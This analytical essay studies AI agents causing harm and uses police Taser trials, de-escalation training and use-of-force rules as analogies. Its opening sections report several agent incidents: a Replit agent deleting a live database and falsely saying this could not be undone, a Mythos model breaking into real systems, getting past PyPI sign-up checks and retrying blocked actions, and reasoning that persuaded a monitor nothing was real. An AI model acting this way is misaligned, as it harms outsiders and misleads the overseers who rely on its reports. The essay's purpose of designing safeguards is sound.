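In the Replit case, the freeze did not take away the agent's access to the live database, so nothing stopped a destructive command from running. Tom's Hardware recounts that the user, Jason Lemkin, had already complained of rogue changes and invented data before he discovered the deletion on the ninth day. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. Companies shouldn't rely on an agent's judgment of whether an action can be undone.

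The matplotlib agent did its damage by publishing text, and as in the simulated blackmail, the harm depended on what the agent wrote and about whom. A scheme that rated each tool separately would probably have passed both the blog and the simulation's email account. Outsiders also can't easily tell how far an owner's instructions encouraged an agent to be combative.

Some incidents occur even when nothing blocks the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case where someone asked the model to end one evaluation and it ended every evaluation job on the system, despite warnings to be careful.

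### Mistaken permission or determination to finish

Anthropic replayed parts of three of the incidents with small changes to what the model saw. The replays suggest that some agents mistake access for permission, while others pursue the task regardless of harm to others.

Opus 4.7 came across a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the attack was allowed, partly because it could reach the website from the exercise's network. In replays, it went on to interact with the real site 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, with nearly all of the remaining activity read-only, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. These results suggest that the model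 had misunderstood its permissions.

Mythos 5 needed an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, to publish a package that its target would install. It took over a thousand actions to get past the sign-up checks. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it.

Throughout the task, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. But when Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the task, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in only about 1% of its actions.

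In replays from the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it said the target might be real in about 11% of runs, rising to 88% when it had stronger evidence that the target was real. It carried on in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing there. This behavior fits an agent pursuing an incomplete score better than one confused about its permissions, although nobody can be sure what the model believed.

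### Exits, reminders and blocks

The internal model lost its target because the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. In one set of replays, Anthropic added a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment failed. In every one of these replays, the model abandoned the task within four turns of losing its target. When the replays started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. A similar way to exit sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating in ImpossibleBench. An exit seems to work best when it is offered as soon as the agent meets the obstacle.

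Reminders became less effective within a few turns. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. When this message was the last thing the model had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% with one of its own turns in between, and in 40% with three turns in between. The real runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so by the end a rule in the opening instructions would have been much more than three turns back.

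Anthropic also checked which actions its classifier for coding agents would have denied. The classifier blocks an action outright, gives the agent a reason, and lets it try something else. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's, and only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked much like a normal exercise.

In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again. So blocking one tool is much less useful if the block doesn't cover the next action the agent is likely to try.

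A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because the model's argument that nothing was real had persuaded the monitor too.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four break-ins. This is the opportunity claim, and it is surely right here, but isolation can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had just disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. An agent also sometimes needs internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for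 a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

None of the replays removed the internet connection while leaving the obstacle in place. An agent without the connection couldn't have attacked strangers, but it might have quit sooner or found some other way to cheat. The cases don't show which would have happened, so they don't test the tendency claim.

### From cases to rates

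People hear about an incident because something went wrong, so a collection of incidents can't show how often agents do harm. The rate of harm in real work is how often an agent gets into a situation that encourages harm, multiplied by how often it then does harm. Simulations estimate only the second number, and only for situations chosen because models handled them badly.

Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. By contrast, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of the simulated exercises. The transcripts came from different models, which may explain some of the gap, but most of it is presumably because an agent rarely reaches a dead end while it has an open connection to somebody else's systems.

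The initial search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe. Seven runs out of 481 million is not a meaningful rate, because Anthropic searched broadly and included many agents that had no opportunity to break into anything.

Suppose an agent reaches such a dead end in one task out of 10,000. A model that does harm in 82% of dead ends would do harm about once in 12,200 tasks, and a model that does harm in 31% of them would do so about once in 32,300. A company can make dead ends less frequent by fixing unreliable tools and broken quit commands. It can also measure how often they occur without waiting for an accident, by counting the tasks in which its agent runs out of permitted ways to finish.

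Data from ordinary use suggest that harmful actions are rare. In a document covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and says all of these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. At that rate, an agent that produces a million completions a month could still take unwanted actions in up to a hundred of them.

The earlier finding that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible doesn't measure how often agents escalate. Anthropic's example of such a call is sending an email to a customer, so many of those calls may have been routine and exactly what the user wanted. The billing agent would add to the count every time it answered a complaint. The same study found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, so its figures mostly describe agents that were already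 limited and can't show what those agents would do with more freedom.

The study also has some evidence of agents taking the milder course of asking. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped on its own, 12% were to request missing credentials or access and 11% were to get approval before acting. Anthropic does not report how often Claude found another way to get access instead.

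## Police field trials: new weapons and de-escalation training

The experiment missing for AI agents is to add a severe tool and change nothing else. Police researchers have come close to running it with people. In London, they randomly chose which shifts would include a Taser, which fires two wired darts and disables a person with an electric shock, and counted every kind of force the officers used. Elsewhere, they taught officers to slow encounters down and checked whether the officers then used less force.

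Police officers resemble the billing agent in some ways. They choose between options of very different severity, often after somebody has refused to do what they asked, and they can often wait or call for help instead. But unlike the agent, officers get frightened and hurt, and the people they deal with can see what they carry. As an analogy, the trials can suggest what to measure in an agent and which remedies to test, but they aren't evidence about AI.

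### A Taser that officers hardly used

The City of London Police, which covers the capital's business district, was the first force in England and Wales to try giving Tasers to its frontline officers more widely. *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment run during this change, from June 2016 to June 2017. The experiment compared 400 shifts randomly assigned a Taser-carrying officer with 400 shifts that had no Taser. Officers dealt with 5,981 incidents across these shifts.

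| Measure | Taser shifts compared with other shifts |
|---|---|
| Force by officers carrying a Taser | 48% higher |
| Force by their colleagues without one | 19% higher |
| Force by all officers | 23% higher |
| Assaults on officers | 6 against 3 |
| Complaints | 5 against 9 |

"Force" covered everything from handcuffing to irritant spray. According to the University of Cambridge, where Ariel works, officers drew a Taser only nine times during the study and fired it twice.

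Most of the extra force was therefore not Taser use. The colleagues had no Tasers, yet they used force 19% more often. Nine Taser drawings could explain the whole 23% rise only if officers had used force no more than about 40 times in all 400 shifts without Tasers, including every handcuffing.

This is the closest thing in policing to the tendency claim. A log of Taser discharges would have shown two events and no problem.

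Ariel and colleagues think that suspects became more aggressive when they saw the Taser, and that officers responded with more force. Psychologists call aggression prompted by the sight of a weapon the *weapons effect*, after a 1967 laboratory experiment by Leonard Berkowitz in which people gave electric shocks with a rifle in view. Suspects' injuries and complaints did not rise, which the researchers take as a sign that officers weren't the first to become aggressive. They suggest keeping Tasers out of sight.

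The evidence for that sequence of events is thin, because both splits could easily have arisen by chance. If Tasers made no difference, nine assaults would still split at least as unevenly as six to three about half the time, and fourteen complaints would split at least as unevenly as nine to five about 40% of the time.

The Tasers may also have changed how the officers behaved. An officer with a Taser may feel safer stepping into an argument, and so may their partner. A trial with some Tasers visible and others hidden under a jacket would help separate the two explanations, because suspects can't react to a weapon they don't know about. The City of London Police said after the trial that it was looking at different holsters and positions.

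In *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*, the Police Federation of England and Wales, which represents rank-and-file officers, rejected the findings. It objected that the police force studied is unusual, with fewer than 700 officers, and that six assaults against three is a tiny number to build a theory on. Both objections are fair. The unusual setting makes the result hard to generalise, but it doesn't explain why the use of force rose on the shifts with Tasers.

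A more serious objection is that, as the Federation says, officers with Tasers get sent to more dangerous incidents. Randomising the shifts doesn't prevent this, because a controller can still send the Taser officer to the most dangerous call. That could explain why carriers used more force than their colleagues. It explains the 23% rise across all officers less well, since moving a dangerous call from one officer to another doesn't add any force overall. It could explain that rise only if shifts with a Taser also took on calls that other teams would otherwise have handled.

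The Federation also argues that Tasers deter violence. It says that officers nationally resolve 85% of incidents involving a Taser by aiming its red dot at the person, without firing. But police statistics in England and Wales count aiming the dot as a use of force, and the figure doesn't show how those incidents would have ended without a Taser.

David Lawes, a chief superintendent in the force and a co-author of the study, defended the introduction of Tasers as proportionate. He said that the force had updated its training in response to the study and that other forces wanted to repeat the experiment. Amnesty UK told the *Independent* that the study reinforced its warnings about Tasers becoming normal in day-to-day policing (Doherty, 2018, *Police officers armed with Tasers more likely to be attacked*).

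Benjamin (2020), a social psychologist who has come to doubt the weapons effect, calculated on his blog that the trial's effect was under a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small. He nevertheless praised the researchers for testing the idea outside a laboratory. The effect is small partly because officers use force in a minority of encounters, so even a large percentage rise can look small next to the ordinary variation between encounters. But the trial covered only one police force, and an unusual one, so it is a weak basis for a general rule.

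### A Taser that officers used a lot

Until March 2010, Chicago police issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. The department then gave about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. Patrol officers used them often enough for researchers to study what the weapon replaced. In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, Ba and Grogger (2018) used reports on 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015 to compare changes in patrol officers' use of force with changes among sergeants, who had Tasers throughout.

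They start with a simple model of an officer's choice. Each option has drawbacks: the time it takes, the chance that somebody gets hurt and the risk of a disciplinary penalty. Without a Taser, the officer talks to people who resist a little, grabs those who resist more and draws a gun on the most dangerous. A Taser fits between grabbing and shooting. If it has smaller drawbacks for the officer than a gun in some encounters, it will replace some shootings, as many police departments hope. But it may also have smaller drawbacks than wrestling or a long conversation, and then it will replace milder options too, which critics call "lazy cop syndrome".

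The table gives the estimated effect of issuing Tasers on the number of incidents per 100 patrol officers per month. It sorts incidents by the most severe force used.

| Type of force | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Minor, such as holds | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Intermediate, such as pepper spray | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Taser | +0.52 | +0.51 |
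| Major, such as strikes | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Firearm | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| All reported incidents | +0.28 | −0.37 |

For the first two and a half years, Tasers mostly added to other kinds of force rather than replacing them. Total use-of-force incidents rose by about 10%, although the estimate is only marginally significant. There was some sign that officers used mild force less often, but no sign that they used severe force less often.

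In late 2012, the department bought a new Taser model and retrained its officers. By then, the manufacturer had added material to its training on medical risks and on officers' personal liability for excessive force. After the retraining, officers used Tasers in place of both milder and harsher types of force, and Ba and Grogger estimate that having Tasers reduced total force by about 14%.

That estimate depends heavily on the sergeants' rate. Patrol officers reported 2.59 incidents per 100 officers a month before they had Tasers and 2.63 after the retraining, so their rate hardly changed. The reduction appears because the sergeants' rate rose from 1.62 to 2.03, and the method assumes that the patrol officers' rate would have risen just as much without Tasers. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010, which supports the assumption, but those trends may have diverged over the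 next five years. The retraining also reached both groups at once, so the study can't isolate its effect. Ba and Grogger's conclusion that training "appears to matter" is reasonable, but the data don't support a much stronger one.

Officers got hurt in a smaller share of incidents once they had Tasers, while the share in which members of the public got hurt stayed the same. The study found no significant effect on gun use, even with 733 firearm incidents in the data.

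An earlier experiment on a training ground had suggested otherwise. Ba and Grogger describe simulated encounters involving two groups of 32 officers, one of which carried Tasers in addition to its usual weapons. When facing a potentially lethal threat, 17 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of those with Tasers. Officers who substitute Tasers for guns in a simulation may not do so on the street. The same caution applies to AI agents, because most of the evidence about them comes from simulations.

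The billing agent's lock tool is a middle option of this kind. A company might add it hoping the agent will lock accounts it would otherwise have deleted, but the agent might use it on accounts where it would otherwise have placed only a hold. The company would notice this only if it counted holds as well as deletions.

Research on heavier police equipment is harder to interpret. Through the 1033 program, the US Defense Department passes surplus military equipment to local police. *Militarization and Police Violence* (Delehanty, Mewhirter et al., 2017) found that police killed more civilians where they had received more of this equipment. But the department did not distribute it at random, and police departments that expect violence may ask for more.

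Two papers from 2021 then cast doubt on the records behind research on the program. Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues could not reproduce earlier findings that the military equipment reduced crime (*Counterevidence of Crime-Reduction Effects from Federal Grants of Military Equipment to Local Police*). Lowande studied departments that had to return equipment after a federal recall and found little or no effect on violent crime or officers' safety (*Police Demilitarization and Violent Crime*). A recall is the closest police equivalent of taking a tool away from an agent, but Lowande measured crime and safety, not how much force officers used. The two papers therefore weaken the case that the equipment has benefits, but leave open whether it causes harm.

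### Training officers to slow down

De-escalation training tries to change how officers handle resistance without changing their equipment. Police have no agreed definition of it, but most courses teach officers to listen, to use time and distance to stay safe, and to call for extra help. A 2020 review found 64 evaluations of such training, mainly in nursing and psychiatry and none in policing.

*Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) found eight reasonably rigorous studies of police officers' behavior in the field after training. It does not include a large English trial, *The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police* (Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues, 2024). The table includes all nine studies.

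| Place | Officers | How officers were compared | Force | Injuries to the public | Injuries to officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | 1,049 | Random order of training, three groups | −28% | −26% | −36% |
| Indianapolis | 1,563 | Random order of training, three groups | −20% | −25% | No clear change |
| Avon and Somerset, England | 1,843 | Training by due date, 52 weekly groups | −8% to −11% | −33% | No clear change |
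| Chicago | 2,070 | Randomised trial | −23% | Not measured | −48% |
| Tempe | 216 | Randomised by squad | No clear change | −58% | No clear change |
| Virginia Beach | 294 | Randomised by officer | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | 451 | Randomised trial | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cincinnati | 893 | Not randomised | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
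| Camden County | 432 | Not randomised | −40% | Not measured | Not measured |

The Louisville course, called Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT), is one of the most widely used in the United States. It is for encounters with people who are behaving erratically and don't have a gun. According to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, an entry in the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, officers learn a five-step method for making decisions. They practise taking a "tactical pause" to work out a plan, keeping enough distance to have time to react, and working as a team when several are present. Officers aren't taught to avoid force when they need it.

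The Louisville police gave all their patrol officers two days of training between February and November 2019. The researchers used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which everyone eventually gets the training and those still waiting serve as the comparison. They sorted nine police divisions into three groups and chose the order of training at random. In 2018, before any training, officers used force against 458 people, so a 28% reduction is about 130 fewer people a year.

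Three groups can go in only six possible orders, so randomising the order protects less against bias from differences between the groups than the word "randomised" implies. The estimates also depend on how well the statistical model accounts for other changes in Louisville during 2019 and early 2020.

*Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a second trial of the same course in Indianapolis, where a shortage of officers had led the police to cut the course to eight hours and drop the practice scenarios. The number of people subjected to force still fell by 19.6% in the first year, and most of that reduction remained after 18 months.

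But arrests fell by 15.3% in the same period, and officers are more likely to use force when they arrest someone. Allowing for this, Engel and colleagues put the effect of the training between 5.0% and 19.6%. The larger figure is fair if arrests fell because the training made officers more willing to settle matters without one, while the smaller is closer to the truth if they fell because of the shortage of officers.

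The English trial is less open to this objection, because arrests rose by 4.4% over the year of training. Sanders and colleagues studied Avon and Somerset Police, which covers Bristol and the surrounding countryside. The force had trained officers with repetitive drills meant to make physical techniques automatic. From September 2021, it replaced the drills with two days of role play in five situations where police often meet resistance, such as a street fight or a custody booking.

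Officers went through each situation several times without knowing how much resistance they would meet. *Police use of force* (King's College London, 2024) gives the example of a neighbour reporting shouting and a loud bang. Officers might find a bickering couple who do as they ask, or an aggressive person with a knife. Trainers could pause or rewind the scene. They retaught techniques only when someone was struggling, so officers mostly practised choosing between skills they already had.

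Before training, 11.2% of officers used force in a given week. Training reduced that by between 0.90 and 1.23 percentage points, depending on how the researchers adjusted for changes over time. The university's announcement used the larger figure, a relative drop of 10.9%. The smaller figure, a relative drop of 8.0%, is probably the safer estimate, because the comparison year included pandemic lockdowns and this figure adjusts for each week of the study separately.

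Physical restraint fell by 14%. Handcuffing people who were cooperating did not clearly change, nor did drawing or using a weapon. The chance that an officer injured a member of the public in a given week fell by a third, much more than the use of force did, so officers may have used force more gently as well as less often.

Officers in the English trial took the training when their annual refresher was due, not in random order. The due date probably has little to do with how violent an officer's work is, and Sanders and colleagues found only a trivial difference in earlier use of force between those trained sooner and later. They also had data on every officer from before the trial. But officers write their own force reports, and a course that requires them to justify every use of force could also change what they write down.

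The Chicago course, Situational Decision-Making, addresses how officers interpret an encounter. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) argues that officers under mental strain settle on an explanation for someone's behaviour too quickly. Over four sessions, officers learned to recognise signs of stress in themselves and to consider other explanations before acting. According to *Situational Decision-Making*, by the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which developed the course with the Chicago police, trained officers were 23% less likely to use force. They also made 23% fewer discretionary arrests without recovering fewer guns or serving fewer warrants. The 48% drop in officer injuries is measured by days off work, and officers can be hurt at work in many ways that don't involve force.

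### Trials that found no drop in force

In Tempe, Arizona, researchers randomly chose which police squads would take a de-escalation course, with 109 officers in the trained squads and 107 in the others. The course taught officers to plan, take their time, move to a better position and call in other resources. White, Orosco and Watts (2023) compared the use of force in the six months before and after the course. Force fell in both groups, probably because of the pandemic, and the course made no clear difference to the total.

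Yet trained officers did behave differently when they used force, as Orosco, White and Watts (2025) report in *Can De-escalation Training Reduce Use of Force and Injuries to Citizens*. They spent significantly longer at the scene, used fewer strikes and takedowns, and were less likely to injure anyone, with no added risk to themselves. The result for strikes and takedowns is less certain, because researchers who compare many types of force are likely to find a difference in one or two by chance.

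Most police encounters involve no force, so the team studied those as well. For *Beyond Force and Injuries*, they telephoned 282 people who had recently dealt with the police and reviewed body-camera footage of 476 encounters. People who had met a trained officer were more likely to be satisfied with how the officer had treated them, according to CNA's *The Design, Delivery, and Evaluation of Police De-escalation Training* (2024).

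The trial may have been too small to detect a drop in force. At the rate Chicago patrol officers reported before 2010, 109 officers would use force about 17 times in six months. A 20% reduction would mean three or four fewer incidents, too few to distinguish from chance. Tempe may count force differently, but every small department has the same problem.

In Virginia Beach, researchers checked whether officers were using what they had learned. McLean, Bussey, Nix and colleagues (2025), in *Police De-escalation Training and Its Effects on Communication*, watched hundreds of hours of body-camera footage and found that trained officers communicated better, but their use of force didn't fall. That makes it harder to attribute the result to officers not applying their training. In the blog post *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?*, Nix compares good communication to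 satellite navigation, which gives better directions without making the journey shorter. Force is rare and depends on the call, the person and the department's rules as well as on what the officer says.

The four largest studies all found a drop in force, while the three smallest trials found none. The small trials may have had too few officers to detect a drop. Trained and untrained officers in a small department also attend the same calls, so the untrained ones may pick up the new habits and hide the effect. Another possible explanation is that three of the four largest studies compared officers trained at different times, so other changes in those years could have affected the results. Chicago's trial is the main evidence against this explanation, since it was large and did not depend on the order of training.

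Engel and Cherkauskas conclude that only two of the six courses in their review, ICAT and Situational Decision-Making, have evidence of reducing force. Adding the English course would make it three out of seven. Part of the evidence for ICAT is weaker than it looks, because the 40% fall in Camden County came from comparing the department with 36 others in New Jersey, and an analysis of individual officers there found no significant effect on serious force. Engel also led the studies in Louisville, Indianapolis and Cincinnati, but the review includes the Cincinnati study's finding of no effect despite this overlap.

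### What carries over to agents

Ariel and colleagues prefer the explanation that force rose in London because suspects saw the officers' Tasers. This has no counterpart in office work, since a customer can't see that the billing agent has a delete tool and won't become angrier because of it. But the agent can see its own tools, so something similar could happen to it if force rose because officers knew they had a Taser. The trial's results don't show which explanation is right. They give a good reason to test the tendency claim on agents, but it would be a mistake to treat the 48% as a prediction.

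The training applies more directly to an AI agent. When the ledger stops responding, the agent can take a tactical pause by waiting a minute and trying again. It can place a hold on the disputed charge, which, like keeping distance, gives everyone more time without settling the matter. Referring the case is the equivalent of calling for more officers. As in the Chicago course, the agent could also list other explanations for the error and check which one fits before treating the outage as a reason to lock the account. The agent can already do all of this with mild tools, just as most of the English officers already had the skills they practised.

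Officers in Tempe spent longer at the scene, and a billing agent that waits or refers a case will close fewer complaints a day. A company that scores its agent on speed would therefore discourage the de-escalation it trained the agent to use.

The police trials also give reason not to rely on what an agent says about its methods. In Indianapolis, officers' attitudes to force improved right after the course and many had slipped back four months later, but the reduction in force lasted. In Virginia Beach, officers communicated better with people but used just as much force. Changes in attitudes and communication did not reliably match changes in force. Similarly, models in PropensityBench called a tool unsafe and then used it. A test of training for agents should therefore count severe actions.

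The best randomised result, in Louisville, was a 28% reduction in force. That is worthwhile for a police department, which can't do without force altogether. But for a billing agent whose mistakes include deleting a customer's history, a 28% reduction would leave far too many mistakes. Training agents to prefer mild tools has so far reduced needless use of powerful ones without eliminating it, so training can supplement a hard block on irreversible actions but can't replace it.

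Agents are much easier to study than police officers. Police researchers in London observed only nine assaults in a year, and trained officers work alongside untrained ones, who may learn from them. A developer can run thousands of separate copies of an agent through the same ledger failure, and no copy will learn from the others.

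## Use-of-force rules: what a ranked ladder does and does not do

Many American police departments also try to limit force with a *force continuum*, a written policy that ranks kinds of force by severity and ties each to a level of resistance. A company could similarly rank its billing agent's tools, from reading records up to deleting an account.

### The rungs

The US National Institute of Justice's *The Use-of-Force Continuum* (2009) gives a typical example.

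| Rung | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| Presence | Turns up and behaves professionally, without threats |
| Speech | Gives calm commands, then shorter and louder ones |
| Empty hands, soft | Grabs, holds, locks a joint |
| Empty hands, hard | Punches, kicks |
| Less-lethal weapons | Uses a baton, a chemical spray or a Taser |
| Lethal force | Uses a firearm, and only against a serious threat to someone |

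Apart from the limit on lethal force, this list barely specifies when an officer may use each rung. Most departments fill the gap by ranking resistance as well. Terrill, Paoline and Ingram (2011), in *Assessing Police Use of Force Policy and Outcomes*, surveyed a random sample of American police agencies and found that over 80% used a continuum. Of those, 73% had a linear design, essentially a ladder. Another 10% had a matrix, a grid with resistance along one side and force along the other. In the matrix used in St. Petersburg, Florida, ticks showed how much force an officer could use against, say, a physically aggressive person. A further 10% had a wheel, with the officer in the middle and the options around the edge.

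Departments agreed much less about how to order the levels of force. The survey found 123 different rankings, with three to nine levels each. Nearly 60% of agencies put Tasers at the same level as batons, a quarter with punches and kicks, 13% with painful holds, and 2% with deadly force. In Albuquerque, an officer could use a Taser on someone who resisted only verbally, while St. Petersburg required active physical resistance.

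Where a policy ranks a weapon seems to affect how often officers use it. *Examining the Impact of Police Use of Force Policy Characteristics* (Shelfer, 2024) describes two studies in which officers used Tasers less where the policy ranked them higher. But a survey of 259 agencies found that looser Taser rules went with more Taser use and fewer fatal shootings. Ranking a middle option too high may leave officers without an option between using their hands and using a gun.

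### Whether stricter rules reduce force

Terrill and colleagues then compared eight cities with different policies, using two years of records and a survey of patrol officers. The table gives each city's rank, where 1 is the best of the eight.

| City | Design | Force for the workload | Force for the resistance met | Injuries to the public | Complaints | Officers' view of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
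| Columbus | Ladder, force only | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Fort Wayne | Ladder, force only | 8 | 7 | 4 | 5= | 3 |
| Charlotte | Ladder tied to resistance | 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Portland | Ladder tied to resistance | 7 | 8 | 5 | 5= | 7 |
| Albuquerque | Ladder tied to resistance | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Knoxville | Ladder tied to resistance | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| St. Petersburg | Matrix | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
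| Colorado Springs | Wheel | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

No policy design came out best overall. Columbus and Fort Wayne both ranked force without explicitly tying it to resistance, yet Columbus officers used the least force relative to the resistance they met and Fort Wayne officers used nearly the most. St. Petersburg did best on injuries and complaints with the policy that its own officers found least useful. Some of the measures may also be misleading. Charlotte's officers rarely used force but injured people most often when they did, perhaps because they saved force for the worst encounters. Terrill and colleagues admit to "a sense of letdown" and decline to recommend any of the policies.

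*Police Use Of Less Lethal Force* (Terrill and Paoline, 2017) examined 3,340 incidents in three departments and found that officers under the strictest policy used force less readily than the others. This is the best direct evidence that a restrictive ladder restrains people. However, the study compares only three departments, and a chief who writes a strict policy may well train and discipline officers differently too. The data also cover only incidents in which officers used force, so they can't show whether the policy made such incidents rarer.

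Shelfer's own study covered many more departments and found no clear effect from having a continuum. It tested eight rules promoted by Campaign Zero, a police reform group, in 114 large city departments, and one of those rules was to have a specific continuum. After adjusting for crime, region and other differences, Shelfer estimated that departments with a continuum recorded 17% more force per arrest, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% less to 80% more. That range includes both a useful reduction and a large increase.

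The one large effect in the same analysis came from reporting rules. Departments that required officers to report all physical force, not just force that led to an injury or a complaint of one, recorded 81% more of it. Much of the apparent difference between two departments may therefore come from what they count. Shelfer also had to rely on published policies, and found that one department's annual report described a continuum missing from its policy.

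The evidence is stronger for rules on shooting. According to Shelfer, a 1973 study of 50 agencies in Los Angeles County found that those with the strictest rules had fewer than half as many police shootings as those with the loosest. Shootings also fell after New York tightened its rules in 1972, with no rise in deaths or injuries among officers. These rules banned particular acts, such as shooting at a fleeing suspect, and were much simpler than a ladder.

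Even a clear ban needs someone to enforce it. In 1973, Philadelphia stopped allowing officers to shoot any fleeing felon and let them shoot only in immediate defence of life. Shootings went up, and researchers blamed the mayor, Frank Rizzo, whose stated approach to policing translates as "bust their heads". The city dropped the rule a year later. After Rizzo left office, the city brought it back under a reforming commissioner, and shootings fell and stayed down through the 1980s.

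Nobody seems to have tested a continuum in a proper trial. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, looked for rigorous American studies of any reform that might reduce police force or complaints. Of the 18 studies they kept, ten evaluated body-worn cameras, five evaluated training, and none evaluated a continuum.

### Reporting a pointed gun

An officer can also use a gun without firing it. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Firearms and Other Deadly Force* argues that just drawing one makes an encounter more likely to escalate. A department that records only shots fired will miss these cases, so some departments require a report whenever an officer points a gun at someone.

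Jennings and Rubado (2017), in *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, compared over 1,100 city and county departments, using records of 5,141 fatal police shootings from 2000 to 2015. This rule was the only policy they examined that was associated with a significantly lower death rate. Writing for Good Authority, they estimate that at least 40 fewer people would have died if the ten departments with the highest death rates had adopted the rule. They found no link between the rule and the number of officers killed.

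The researchers say they haven't shown cause and effect. They knew departments' policies only for 2013, when about 46% had the rule, and some of those may have adopted it after most of the deaths in the data. Their interviews with police officials also suggested that the departments most eager to follow good practice were the most likely to adopt the rule, and those departments may have had fewer shootings anyway.

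A study of one department over time avoids some of these problems. *Can police shootings be reduced by requiring officers to document* (Shjarback, White and Bishopp, 2021) examines Dallas, which introduced the rule in January 2013. In an article reprinted by the Texas blog Grits for Breakfast (2021), the researchers report that police shootings fell from an average of 15.3 a year in the ten years before the rule to 13.0 in the six years after it. The share of officers injured in these incidents did not rise.

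The drop in the average could easily be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the true rate had never changed. The study's statistical model found a significant decline, but it began in late 2015, almost three years after the rule. By then the 2014 shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, had put American police departments under scrutiny, and the study did not compare Dallas with another city.

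The other result is more persuasive. Among shootings in which the person had a gun or the officer thought so, the share in which the officer had mistaken a harmless object, such as a phone, for a gun fell from 18% to 4%. The numbers are small, since 4% of the roughly 78 shootings after the rule would be only three. But chance is a less likely explanation here, and the mechanism makes sense, because an officer who hesitates to point a gun has longer to see what the other person is holding.

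The reports are hard to interpret, as Chicago's experience shows. WTTW News' *The Number of Times CPD Officers Pointed Their Guns at People Increased* (2025) reports that Chicago officers pointed guns at people 4,209 times in 2024, nearly 44% more than in 2022. The department's monitors couldn't tell whether a similar rise in all reported force came from more force or better reporting. Over the same period, the number of people shot by police fell from 17 a year to 12. Chicago required the reports throughout, so these figures don't test the rule's effect, but they suggest that the number of threats is a poor proxy for the number of shootings.

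### The case against ladders

Critics of the continuum object first that a ladder suggests an officer has to climb every rung in turn. An officer facing someone with a raised gun has no time to try a firm voice, then a wrist lock, then pepper spray. Terrill and colleagues quote one critic, Petrowski, who complained that the continuum offers "a mechanical application" when officers should be assessing the threat.

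The ladder also differs from the law. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that force during an arrest must be objectively reasonable given all the facts. Most ladders are based on only one of those facts, how much the person is resisting. Shelfer gives the example of an elderly suspect who pushes an officer. The push counts as active resistance, so under most ladders the officer could respond with a tackle, a Taser or a baton, though a court might well find any of these unreasonable.

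Some police officers have the opposite worry, that a ladder forbids force the law would allow and exposes them to lawsuits if they skip a rung. This objection is weaker, because the law sets a minimum standard of restraint and a department may ask for more. The case of the elderly suspect is harder for defenders of ladders, because the officer follows the policy and still does something wrong.

The main alternative is a decision cycle. The Police Executive Research Forum, a research and membership body for police leaders, promotes a version called the critical decision-making model. An officer gathers information, assesses the threat, considers what the law and department policy allow, chooses an option, acts, and then reviews the result and repeats the cycle. The cycle does not make a punch the natural next step after a failed command. The ICAT course teaches this five-step method, so the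 drop in force in Louisville is weak evidence for it. The course also taught distance and teamwork, and nobody has separated their effects.

Defenders of ladders reply that departments never wrote the rule the critics are attacking. The National Institute of Justice accepts that officers can jump between levels within seconds. Charlotte's police wrote into their policy that it was "not designed to be a step by step progression".

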